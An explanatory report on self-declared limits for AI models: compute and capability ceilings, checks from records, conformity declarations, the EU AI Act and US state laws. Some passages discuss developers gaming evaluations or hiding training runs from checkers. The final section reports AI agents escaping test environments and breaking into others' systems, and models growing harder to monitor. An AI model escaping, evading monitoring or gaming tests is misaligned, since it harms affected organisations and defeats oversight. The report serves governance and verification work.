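# Declared operating limits for AI models: self-declaration, acceptance by operators and checks from records

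## What is a declared operating limit, and what counts as checking it without inspection?

A declared operating limit is a restriction on an AI model's compute, capability, scale or manner of use that the model's developer states and an operator agrees to keep. The developer trains the model. The operator runs it or hosts it for others, such as a bank that deploys it for its staff or a cloud company that rents out the machines. The statement is normally a self-declaration, which the developer makes on its own responsibility and without outside approval. An operator or regulator that accepts it relies on a model it has not examined.

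Developers have recently begun to propose such restraints for themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed common limits that companies would not cross until they can better understand and monitor how their models behave. According to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026), he gave no figure for the first limit and no date. A week later Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, announced that his company was postponing the first and most expensive stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) is based on Amodei's own essay, and he acknowledges in the essay's notes that smaller-scale research continues. An outsider checking whether Anthropic keeps to the delay has to start from Amodei's own statement.

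### Weights, training and FLOP

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers it uses to predict what comes next in a text. The weights are stored in a file, which anyone who holds it can copy. Training produces the weights. The computer reads text in fragments called tokens, predicts each next token, measures its error and works backwards through the model to adjust the weights. Inference uses the finished model to make predictions without changing the weights. Working backwards takes about twice as much computation as predicting, so training needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) explains. This is one reason energy data can be evidence about a declaration.

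Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it afterwards.

M is a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters (weights), trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developer declares that training used less than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold also used in the EU's AI Act, and that M scores below a stated level on a test of hazardous skills, such as a set of questions on handling dangerous pathogens. A firm wants to run M relying on these two declarations. Anyone can estimate the training compute from the parameter and token counts, but those counts are not enough to estimate the test score.

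### Four kinds of limit

M's developer has declared a compute limit and a capability limit. Two other kinds of limit cover how much the model runs and the environment it runs in. The wording in the table is illustrative.

| Kind of limit | What the ceiling applies to | Possible wording for model M | Who holds the direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Below 10^25 FLOP | The developer, and any cloud company that rented it chips |
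| Deployment scale | Inference compute, or copies running at once | No more than 200 copies at a time | The operator |
| Capability | Score on a stated test | Below the stated score on the hazardous-skills test | Whoever ran the test |
| Configuration | Tools, autonomy, fine-tuning | No internet access, no further training, human approval of every payment | The operator |

Who has to keep a declared limit depends on what it covers. A limit on training compute describes training that has already happened, so the operator can break it only by training the model further. Limits on deployment scale and configuration are promises about future conduct, mostly the operator's, so the developer may have to rely on the operator's statement that they are being kept.

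A limit on scale can also apply to a whole company. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the example of capping AI research and development at 10% of a company's compute. Limits on scale suit activities that need many chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, because smaller jobs could fall within the margin of error of many checks. They concede that a frontier model may be dangerous without running at that scale.

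Capability limits depend on the choice of test. Pachocki's proposal mentions perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity measures general predictive skill, whereas the test for M is about particular hazards, so a model could meet one limit and break the other. Baker and colleagues make the broader point that a checker may prove that a model used fewer than X operations, or scored below Y, without anyone having shown that X or Y addresses the danger.

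Configuration means everything around the weights that changes behaviour: the standing instructions, the tools, the safeguards, any fine-tuning (a shorter round of further training on chosen examples) and the inference compute that the model may use on a task. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes claims about configuration among those worth verifying, such as the claim that safeguards against military use were in place during deployment. Such claims go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software and users' behaviour change.

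### What the developer, the operator and the checker can see

The developer has the most information, including the weights, training logs, bills and unpublished test results. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify even for the people who built them, because current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not reliable enough. A developer can therefore make a false declaration about capability in good faith, though it has less excuse for a wrong compute figure.

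An operator's information about a model depends on how it uses the model. A firm that runs M on its own machines knows how many copies are running, which tools they can reach and how much power they draw, but it did not observe the training. A firm that reaches M over the internet sees only its own questions, the model's answers and an invoice. A cloud company that rented out the chips for the training run knows how long they ran and how much electricity they used, but not necessarily what the customer computed.

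The checker is whoever compares the declaration with evidence, whether an auditor, a regulator, an insurer or the operator itself. Baker and colleagues use two terms from computer security, calling the party that tries to demonstrate compliance the "Prover" and the party that tests the demonstration the "Verifier". Without inspection, the checker works with what the developer and operator hand over, other firms' paperwork and what any customer could find out.

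### Four sources of assurance

Checking a claim about a model does not always require access to the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats access to a system and verification of claims about it as separate capacities. Records and outside testing are options between taking a claim on trust and having full access to the model.

**The developer's word** is the easiest source to obtain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported test results as feasible within a year but says they provide "very little confidence" on their own. A developer can mislead without writing anything false. *Position* (2026), a paper on standard risk documents for AI, lists the ways: publishing only the favourable figures or running the test on unrepresentative questions.

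A check from **records** compares the declaration with logs, invoices, energy data or test transcripts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a thorough log, in which each company would enter every job that its chips run, with the hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for inference would add the model and the number of tokens. The totals show where the compute went. In one made-up disclosure, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% of capacity is idle. For M, a checker could add up the entries for the training run and compare the total with the declared ceiling.

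The developer writes the log, and so could falsify it. *Position* notes that cryptography can protect an entry from later alteration, but that someone outside must still establish that the entry was true when the developer made it. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak against companies under strong pressure to cheat, and argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. A cloud company's invoice or a utility's meter reading is better evidence than the developer's own log, because a false one would normally require a second party's help or error.

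**Outside testing** means querying the model through the service that any customer can use. A checker can put the hazardous-skills questions to M and count the correct answers. Baker and colleagues give three reasons why this falls short. The checker cannot use the public service to learn about models that a company runs only internally. A dishonest developer might recognise the test from the questions or the network address they come from, and supply different answers, though they think this may be difficult. And testing behaviour leaves some questions about a model's history unanswered, such as whether a missing safeguard was never built or was trained away. A checker also cannot work out from M's answers how many operations its training took.

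**Inspection** is direct outside access to the weights, to the hardware that runs the model or to the developer's premises. In practice it overlaps with the other sources. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by the assurance they give. "Limited" assurance relies on the company's own statements and a few weeks of testing with somewhat more access than a customer has. "Moderate" assurance takes months and adds compute records, internal documents and staff interviews. "High" assurance brings full access to the models over several years, and "very high" assurance adds unannounced visits and tamper-evident logs. Brundage and colleagues say that limited and moderate audits miss training runs the company has not disclosed, and that high assurance would catch the major ones if compute is adequately accounted for. A checker with only records and a customer's access has less evidence than a moderate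 audit, and so should also expect to miss undisclosed runs.

### Why anyone would forgo inspection

Trade secrets are the usual reason for avoiding inspection. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, a full declaration of compute use would include the weights and the training code, which are the most valuable things an AI company owns. Anyone who stole the weights could also run the model without any limit. Between states, even the location or capacity of a data centre can be sensitive, because it may reveal other strategic information, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The board sees some promise in confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run agreed code on each other's private data and learn only the result. But it doubts that the protection would hold against every state.

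Inspection also costs money and needs people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and the higher grades, which were not yet feasible in January 2026, several million dollars a year. They describe the uncertainty in these estimates as very high. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

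Jurisdiction also limits inspection, because a regulator cannot simply enter a data centre in another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can rent computing capacity abroad to avoid checks that depend on where the hardware is.

These reasons are weaker for the largest developers than for anyone else. Brundage and colleagues respond to the secrecy argument by noting that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Cost is a weak reason too, since Baker and colleagues describe frontier AI as a billion-dollar undertaking, and $600,000 is less than 0.1 per cent of a billion. The shortage of inspectors and the problem of borders are harder to dismiss. The firm that wants to run M, however, has no right to enter the developer's premises and could hardly pay for an audit of every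 model it considers.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it contains everything it should. Both terms come from nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to make sure that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office until 2013, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that for about twenty years inspectors had concentrated on declared material at declared sites and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

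Checking that a declaration is accurate does not show that it is complete, as Iraq's 1991 declaration illustrates. On 27 April Iraq submitted an inventory that covered only the nuclear material it had already declared to the IAEA, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In mid-May inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre to check that the inventory was accurate and complete, according to the IAEA. An inspector could have found every listed item in place without learning about the uranium-enrichment equipment that Iraqi personnel had buried, dug up again and moved by convoy between sites. Comparing the inventory with Iraq's earlier declarations would not have revealed the equipment either. The second inspection team located it. Guards held the inspectors at the front gate of a military camp while a convoy tried to leave by the back, and the team took photographs.

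Proposals for AI divide the task in the same way. Lifland wants auditors to establish that the compute they can see was used as the company claims, and separately that no compute is hidden from them. Baker and colleagues add that a scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because anyone who cheats will do so where they are least likely to be caught.

Every ceiling is a claim that something did not happen, so checking one requires complete records. Suppose M's developer accurately reports a main training run just under 10^25 FLOP, then trains the same weights for several more weeks on chips rented abroad and leaves that training out of the declaration. Each declared figure is true, but M is over the limit. To rule this out, the checker must account for all the training that went into M. Checking a broader promise, that the developer has trained no model above the threshold, requires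 an account of all the developer's chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes this as combining receipts for everything the chips did, to show what they did not do.

Hans Blix, who led the IAEA at the time of the Iraqi discoveries, accepted that no safeguards system could guarantee that nothing undeclared exists. Rockwood argues, against those who took this as a reason not to try, that inspectors can still search for signs of undeclared activity, and that a thorough search which finds none justifies a high degree of confidence. For M, the signs would be chip purchases, rented capacity or electricity use that the declared training run does not explain.

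## What must a declaration say before an operator can rely on it?

A checker can compare a declaration with records only if the declaration is specific enough to be false. The statement "M is a small model with modest capabilities" rules out very little. An operator needs to know which file the developer means, what figure M stays below, how the developer measured it and when the declaration stops applying. Manufacturers of ordinary products already have a standard form for such declarations, and AI developers could adopt most of it.

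### The supplier's declaration of conformity

A supplier's declaration of conformity is a self-declaration that a product meets specified requirements. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, set the general rules in standard 17050, which applies to any industry. Under its first part, *Conformity assessment* (2004), a declaration must include a unique identification, the issuer's name and contact details, a description of the product and the statement of conformity. It must also include the standards or other requirements concerned, the date and place of issue, the signature and function of an authorised person, and any limits on the declaration's validity.

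The supplier needs evidence before it signs, such as results from a test, a measurement or an audit. It may do this work itself, though ISO and IEC recommend that someone other than the signer review the results. Citing an outside laboratory's report does not reduce the supplier's responsibility. ISO and IEC also reject the word "self-certification", because readers could confuse it with approval by a certification body.

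After signing, the supplier must maintain the declaration and restrict, suspend or withdraw it if necessary. It also needs a procedure for reconsidering the declaration when the product or the standard changes. A declaration for similar products delivered over a period covers each one as delivered. This rule is demanding for a developer that updates its model often, since every update is a new delivery.

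A file of evidence supports the one-page declaration. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 17050-2:2004* (2004), the European edition of the standard's second part, covers what belongs in the file: design documents, test methods and results, an evaluation of those results including any deviations, and the identity and qualifications of whoever did the assessment. The supplier must be able to trace each statement in the declaration to its evidence, and must document any change that affects the declaration's validity. According to the introduction to the second part of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), the reason for keeping this file is that people may accept a declaration more readily if they can ask for the documents behind it.

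However, the standard gives customers no right to see the file. The supplier must show it to the relevant authorities on request and may show it to others. A bank that wants to run M and see the evidence has to negotiate access in its contract.

The standard also assumes there is a requirement to conform to. A maker of electric heaters can cite a published standard that sets the maximum temperature and how to measure it. M's developer may have no equivalent to cite for hazardous skills. In that case, the developer has to write the requirement into the declaration, including the test, the scoring and the ceiling, and the operator has to judge whether the requirement is good enough.

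### FactSheets for AI services

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) proposed using the same form for AI, as a voluntary document that the supplier of an AI service would complete and its customers would examine. The document would cover the service rather than the model or the training data, because customers deal with the service. One service may combine several models, and a system built from safe components may still be unsafe. The same argument applies to M, since a declaration about the weights alone leaves out the configuration.

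The proposed questions cover the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of its data, models and test results). The supplier states which data it tested the service on, which measures it used and why, and whether anyone else has tested the service. It also lists unsuitable uses and gives the date of the last update.

Arnold and colleagues filled in a sample sheet for an invented fingerprint-checking service. Its supplier reports an equal error rate of 3.7% on a public collection of fingerprints, which means that at one setting the service wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people at the same rate, 3.7%. The supplier also discloses that it has tested the service only on call-centre employees, that people with a history of manual labour will get poorer results, and that images from other types of sensor will give extremely poor ones. A call centre with the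 right sensor therefore has some reason to expect an error rate near 3.7%, but a building site doesn't, because its workers do manual labour.

The sheet accepts "proprietary" as an answer, and the fingerprint supplier gives it when asked how it checks for changes in performance over time. This weakness matters more for limits than for general description, because a customer can accept secrecy about an algorithm's design but cannot rely on a declared limit if the supplier keeps the method of measurement secret.

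Arnold and colleagues were stricter about changes. A supplier could add test results to a sheet but never remove them, and any change to the service would require a new version of the sheet. They also thought suppliers should not choose their own measures and test conditions, since a supplier may pick the ones that make its service look good. They argued that with precise common definitions, customers could repeat the tests themselves and the industry could avoid compulsory outside testing. Repeating tests would help check M's test score but not its training compute.

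A FactSheet mostly describes a service and contains few promises about it. It has one question about performance guarantees and none about an expiry date. Arnold and colleagues accepted that customers might still use a service for something its supplier never intended. They suggested that FactSheets could form the basis of service level agreements, contracts in which a supplier commits to a stated standard of service.

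Several kinds of AI documentation now serve part of this purpose. Arnold and colleagues mention model cards, which report how a model performs under various conditions and what uses its makers intend. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them soon after the first version of the FactSheets paper. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models are longer reports of a similar kind. In the EU, the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a standard documentation form. IBM turned the FactSheets idea into a software product, *AI Factsheets*, which collects a model's purpose, measurements and history for the people who validate and approve it. The product is closer to the supporting file than to the signed declaration. Since version 5.3.0, IBM has supported it only as part of a larger governance package.

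### Identifying the exact version

A product name is not enough to identify an AI model, because the developer can change the model and keep the name. Manufacturers who use the UK government's template, *Declaration of Conformity*, enter a type, batch or serial number. Those who use the EU form for products with digital elements, which appears in Better Regulation's *Annex V EU Declaration of conformity* (2024), enter the name, the type and any further information that identifies the product uniquely. Model weights have no serial number, but anyone who holds the file can calculate its cryptographic hash, which identifies the weights better than a serial number would.

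A cryptographic hash is a code that a public algorithm calculates from the contents of a file. The common algorithm SHA-256 produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single weight in a model changes the code. There are about 10^77 possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given one. If the bank's copy of M produces the code in the declaration, the bank has the file that the developer meant.

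M's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and developers usually split a model of that size into many files. The developer can list these files in a manifest, with a hash beside each name, and can include the files that hold the standing instructions, safeguard settings and list of tools so that the manifest also covers the configuration. The developer then signs the manifest digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this list. A single hash of the manifest identifies everything on it.

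A hash identifies a file but does not show whether the model stays within its declared limits. If the training logs, test transcripts and declaration all cite the same hash, the developer cannot later claim that a figure referred to another version. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so if an operator stores each weight in one byte to save memory, the declaration no longer covers its copy, even if the model behaves almost identically.

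### A declaration for model M

The declaration below combines the ISO/IEC items with those that a limit on an AI model needs. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry for model M |
|---|---|
| Identification | Declaration M-07, first issue |
| Issuer | Developer's name and address, with a statement that it takes sole responsibility |
| Object | M, version 1.2, with the SHA-256 hash of the signed manifest |
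| Permitted configuration | Instructions and safeguards as in the manifest; no internet access; no further training; human approval of every payment; at most 200 copies at a time |
| Compute limit | Below 10^25 FLOP |
| Method and error | Operations in all training of these weights, fine-tuning included, from the job logs: 6.3 × 10^24, plus or minus 10% |
| Capability limit | Below 40% on a named hazardous-skills test of 400 questions |
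| Method and error | 124 correct answers (31%), plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, in the permitted configuration, with the prompting methods described in the file |
| Void if | A hash differs, the operator leaves the permitted configuration, or either party learns of a score of 40% or more |
| Expiry | Six months after issue, or earlier if the developer withdraws the declaration |
| Records | Job logs, cloud invoices, test transcripts and the reviewer's notes; kept for ten years; open to authorities and to the operator's auditor |
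| Signature | Name, function, place and date, with the name of the separate reviewer |

The bank can roughly check the compute figure if it knows how much text M was trained on. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, so 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens give 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the top of the stated margin, the total would be 6.9 × 10^24. The true total would have to be 59% higher than the declared one to reach the ceiling of 10^25, and an ordinary counting error is unlikely to be that large. Undeclared training is a bigger worry, so the entry covers all training of these weights.

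The test score has a margin of 4.5 points, which should cover the chance variation from the choice of 400 questions about 95% of the time. M's score could therefore be as high as 35.5% on a very large set of similar questions, which is still below 40%. If M had answered 148 questions correctly, or 37%, the range would have reached almost 42%, and the developer could not have declared the limit with the same confidence. The calculation does not account for poor elicitation. If the testers did not try hard enough to bring out what M can do, both the score and the range are too low.

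The declaration has an expiry date mainly because its test score can become misleading even if the weights don't change, since someone may find a better way of prompting M. Six months is a compromise, because a bank cannot easily replace its approved software every month. The voiding condition about new test results covers discoveries made before the declaration expires.

### How an operator accepts a declaration

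A bank that runs M on its own machines can check the declaration with ordinary technical staff. They first calculate the hashes of the files the bank received and compare them with the manifest. They then compare the bank's planned configuration with the permitted one. If the bank wants M to look up exchange rates on the internet, the declaration does not cover its plan, and the bank must either drop the feature or ask the developer to test M again with internet access. The staff also check the expiry date and whether the limits address the risks the bank cares about.

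A customer that reaches M over the internet never holds the weights, so it cannot calculate their hash. It can record the version name returned with each answer, but the developer supplies that name, so the customer depends on the developer's promise not to change the model without notice.

The contract turns the declaration into obligations on both sides. The bank agrees to stay within the permitted configuration, and the developer agrees to announce new versions in advance and pass on any result that would void the declaration. The contract can also require the developer to give the bank's auditor access to the supporting file, which the ISO/IEC standard leaves to the developer's discretion.

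Each time the bank starts a copy of the model, it logs the model's hash. It also logs the number of copies running, the tools available to them and any change of settings, with the name of the person who approved the change. Someone else can use these entries to check whether the bank has kept its side of the agreement. Suppose the log for one afternoon shows 230 copies running for three hours. The bank has exceeded the scale limit and should report it, with the reason. Under the terms in the table, the declaration is then void until the developer renews it, even though the training and the test happened as declared. Developers can encourage honest reports by renewing quickly after a small, harmless departure.

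### The same chain in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a similar chain of documents for high-risk AI systems, which include those used to select job applicants. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up text of the Act that shows the changes the EU adopted on 8 July 2026. The Act calls the firm that uses a system its "deployer" and uses "operator" for everyone in the chain, including the developer.

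Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on M and the bank uses the tool. The software company is then the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 13 requires it to supply instructions for use with "concise, complete, correct and clear information". The instructions cover the tool's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable misuse that could create risks. They also cover the human oversight and computing resources the tool needs, its expected lifetime and how to collect its logs. Much of the declaration for M has a counterpart in these instructions, but Article 13 does not require a hash or a ceiling on capability.

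The provider also signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47 and keeps it for ten years. For recruitment tools, this is a self-declaration, because the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body.

Importers and distributors must check documents but don't have to test the system. Under Article 23 an importer must verify that the provider has carried out the assessment, drawn up the technical documentation and appointed a representative in the EU, and that the CE marking, the declaration and the instructions accompany the system. Under Article 24 a distributor has less to check. It must verify the marking, the accompanying papers and whether the firms before it in the supply chain have met certain duties. An importer with sufficient reason to think that the system does not conform, or that someone has falsified its papers, must keep it off the market until the provider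 has put this right.

Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to use the tool according to the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep the logs under the bank's control for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A deployer that has seen warning signs therefore cannot rely on the provider's declaration alone.

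These duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

M's developer has separate duties because M is a general-purpose model. Article 53 requires the developer to give information to companies that build on the model, and Annex XII lists the minimum. The developer must tell the software company M's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

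The Annex XII list does not include training compute. Annex XI puts that figure in the file for regulators, along with energy consumption and the number of data points used in training. From Annex XII alone, the software company knows that M has 70 billion parameters but not that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it cannot make even the rough estimate. Annex XII also omits test results, and Annex XI requires them only for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A developer that declares less than this will normally not owe the regulator test results either, so a false compute figure could also keep those results from the regulator. A company that wants to rely on either of M's limits has to ask for more information than the Act requires the developer to give it.

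Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this position with developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They drew up questions that the provider of a recruitment system built on another company's model would have to answer to show that the system complies with the Act. The provider is responsible for the finished system but may not be able to get the technical information it needs to prove compliance. Punzi and colleagues add that the firm using the system may then struggle to oversee it properly. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider and the model's developer to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide.

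### Who answers for a breach

An operator's acceptance of a declaration is not evidence that the declaration is correct. If M's developer miscounted the training compute, the figure is still wrong after the bank signs, and a hundred customers who accept it without checking provide no more evidence than one. Acceptance does change who is responsible when something goes wrong. ISO and IEC give two purposes for a declaration, which are to provide assurance and to make clear who is responsible.

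If M turns out to have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, only the developer made a false statement, provided that the bank had no reason to suspect it. If the bank broke the agreement by connecting M to the internet, the bank is responsible, and the developer can reasonably refuse to stand by the test score. The AI Act divides responsibility similarly for high-risk systems. The provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the EU declaration, and a deployer that ignores the instructions breaches its own duty.

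The Act also attaches a legal consequence to one kind of declared limit. A provider can clearly specify that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If a company does so anyway by changing the system's purpose, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, and Article 25 does not require the original provider to hand over its documentation. The original provider therefore gains some protection by stating the limit, whether or not its customers keep to it.

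## What must AI developers declare today, and how have their declarations held up?

M's developer chose to tell the bank how much compute it used and how M scored. Legislators now require developers of the largest models to make some such statements, though mostly for regulators and the public. In the EU, the duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027.

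### Thresholds that trigger duties

All of these laws use training compute to decide which developers have duties. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose in the EU if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and the AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale. A legal commentary on Mondaq puts the starting threshold in the three American states at 10^26 FLOP. It reports that only a handful of models exceed that figure today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027.

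M's declared total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP makes it a general-purpose model in the EU. It would need 1.6 times as much compute to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 16 times as much to reach the American threshold.

None of these thresholds is a cap. A developer may train a model with 10^27 FLOP and sell it in Paris or Los Angeles if it meets the duties for a model of that size. The 10^25 FLOP ceiling in M's declaration exists only because the developer promised it. If M's true total exceeded that ceiling, the Act would require the developer to notify the Commission and do more safety work, but not to withdraw M for being too large.

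A declaration should state the number itself, because the Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold and a statement such as "M is not a systemic-risk model" could become false without any change to M.

### What the EU requires

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A company that plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP knows this before the run starts, so it cannot wait until the model is finished to notify the Commission. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold.

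The developer may argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk despite its size. It must substantiate the argument, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission is not convinced. This right does not help a developer dispute the calculation, because using it means accepting that the model is over the threshold.

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified it about, it may designate the model itself. It may also designate a smaller model based on other criteria, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it gives new and detailed reasons.

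The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models. If the bank checked the list and did not find M, that would prove little. M's training may have stayed under 10^25 FLOP, or the developer may have miscounted or kept quiet without the Commission noticing.

Article 53 requires M's developer to show its technical documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only when the office asks for it. Officials might therefore not see a false compute figure for years. All developers of general-purpose models must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

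Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to meet these duties. They also held technical discussions with the AI Office during the year before enforcement began.

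Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can go beyond what developers choose to disclose by requesting documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may ask for access through the developer's ordinary programming interface or by further technical means, including the source code.

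WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) states that the maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. In serious cases, the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places the most duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review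 it every year. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from their internal use of such models.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. When Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the New York law in December 2025, it said the state's attorney general could sue large developers that make false statements or fail to submit required reports.

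Illinois is the first of the three to require an outside audit. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent firm every year to assess whether the developer substantially complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish at least a high-level summary of the results within 30 days of receiving the report.

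| Law | Threshold (training compute) | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside check | Maximum fine or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Without undue delay | Evaluation by the AI Office, if it decides on one | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None required | $1 million per violation |
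| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The state laws require less information about the model than M's declaration contains. In Illinois, the report that accompanies a new model must give its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The National Law Review's summary does not list training compute among the required items. A customer can infer from the report that training took more than 10^26 operations, because the reporting duty starts there, but not how many more.

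But these laws give some force to what a company says voluntarily. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, and it can penalise the developer for not following that framework. For example, if a large developer's framework says it will not release any model scoring above 40% on a hazardous-skills test, and it releases one that scores 45%, the attorney general can seek a penalty, even though no Illinois law sets a limit of 40%.

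Two provisions weaken this. The prohibition does not cover a good-faith statement that was reasonable in the circumstances, so a careful developer with a poor test has a defence. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so an operator that wants a fixed limit still needs a contract.

Employees can also reveal what a company leaves out of its paperwork, such as an undeclared training run they worked on. California and Illinois both prohibit retaliation against covered staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the law.

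### The first information requests from Brussels

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. The Mondaq commentary on the requests dates them to 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports she published that weekend.

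The Commission sent one set of questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how these developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor a model after release. As she described them, the questions were more about security and monitoring than the size of training runs. The Commission sent a second set, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies.

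The companies were legally required to answer, although Euractiv explains that a company that didn't would receive another request before any fine. By early November, they had all replied to the security questions and the Commission was analysing their answers, Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

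Some press reports called the Commission's action an investigation as early as October. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, when she told reporters that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was also possible.

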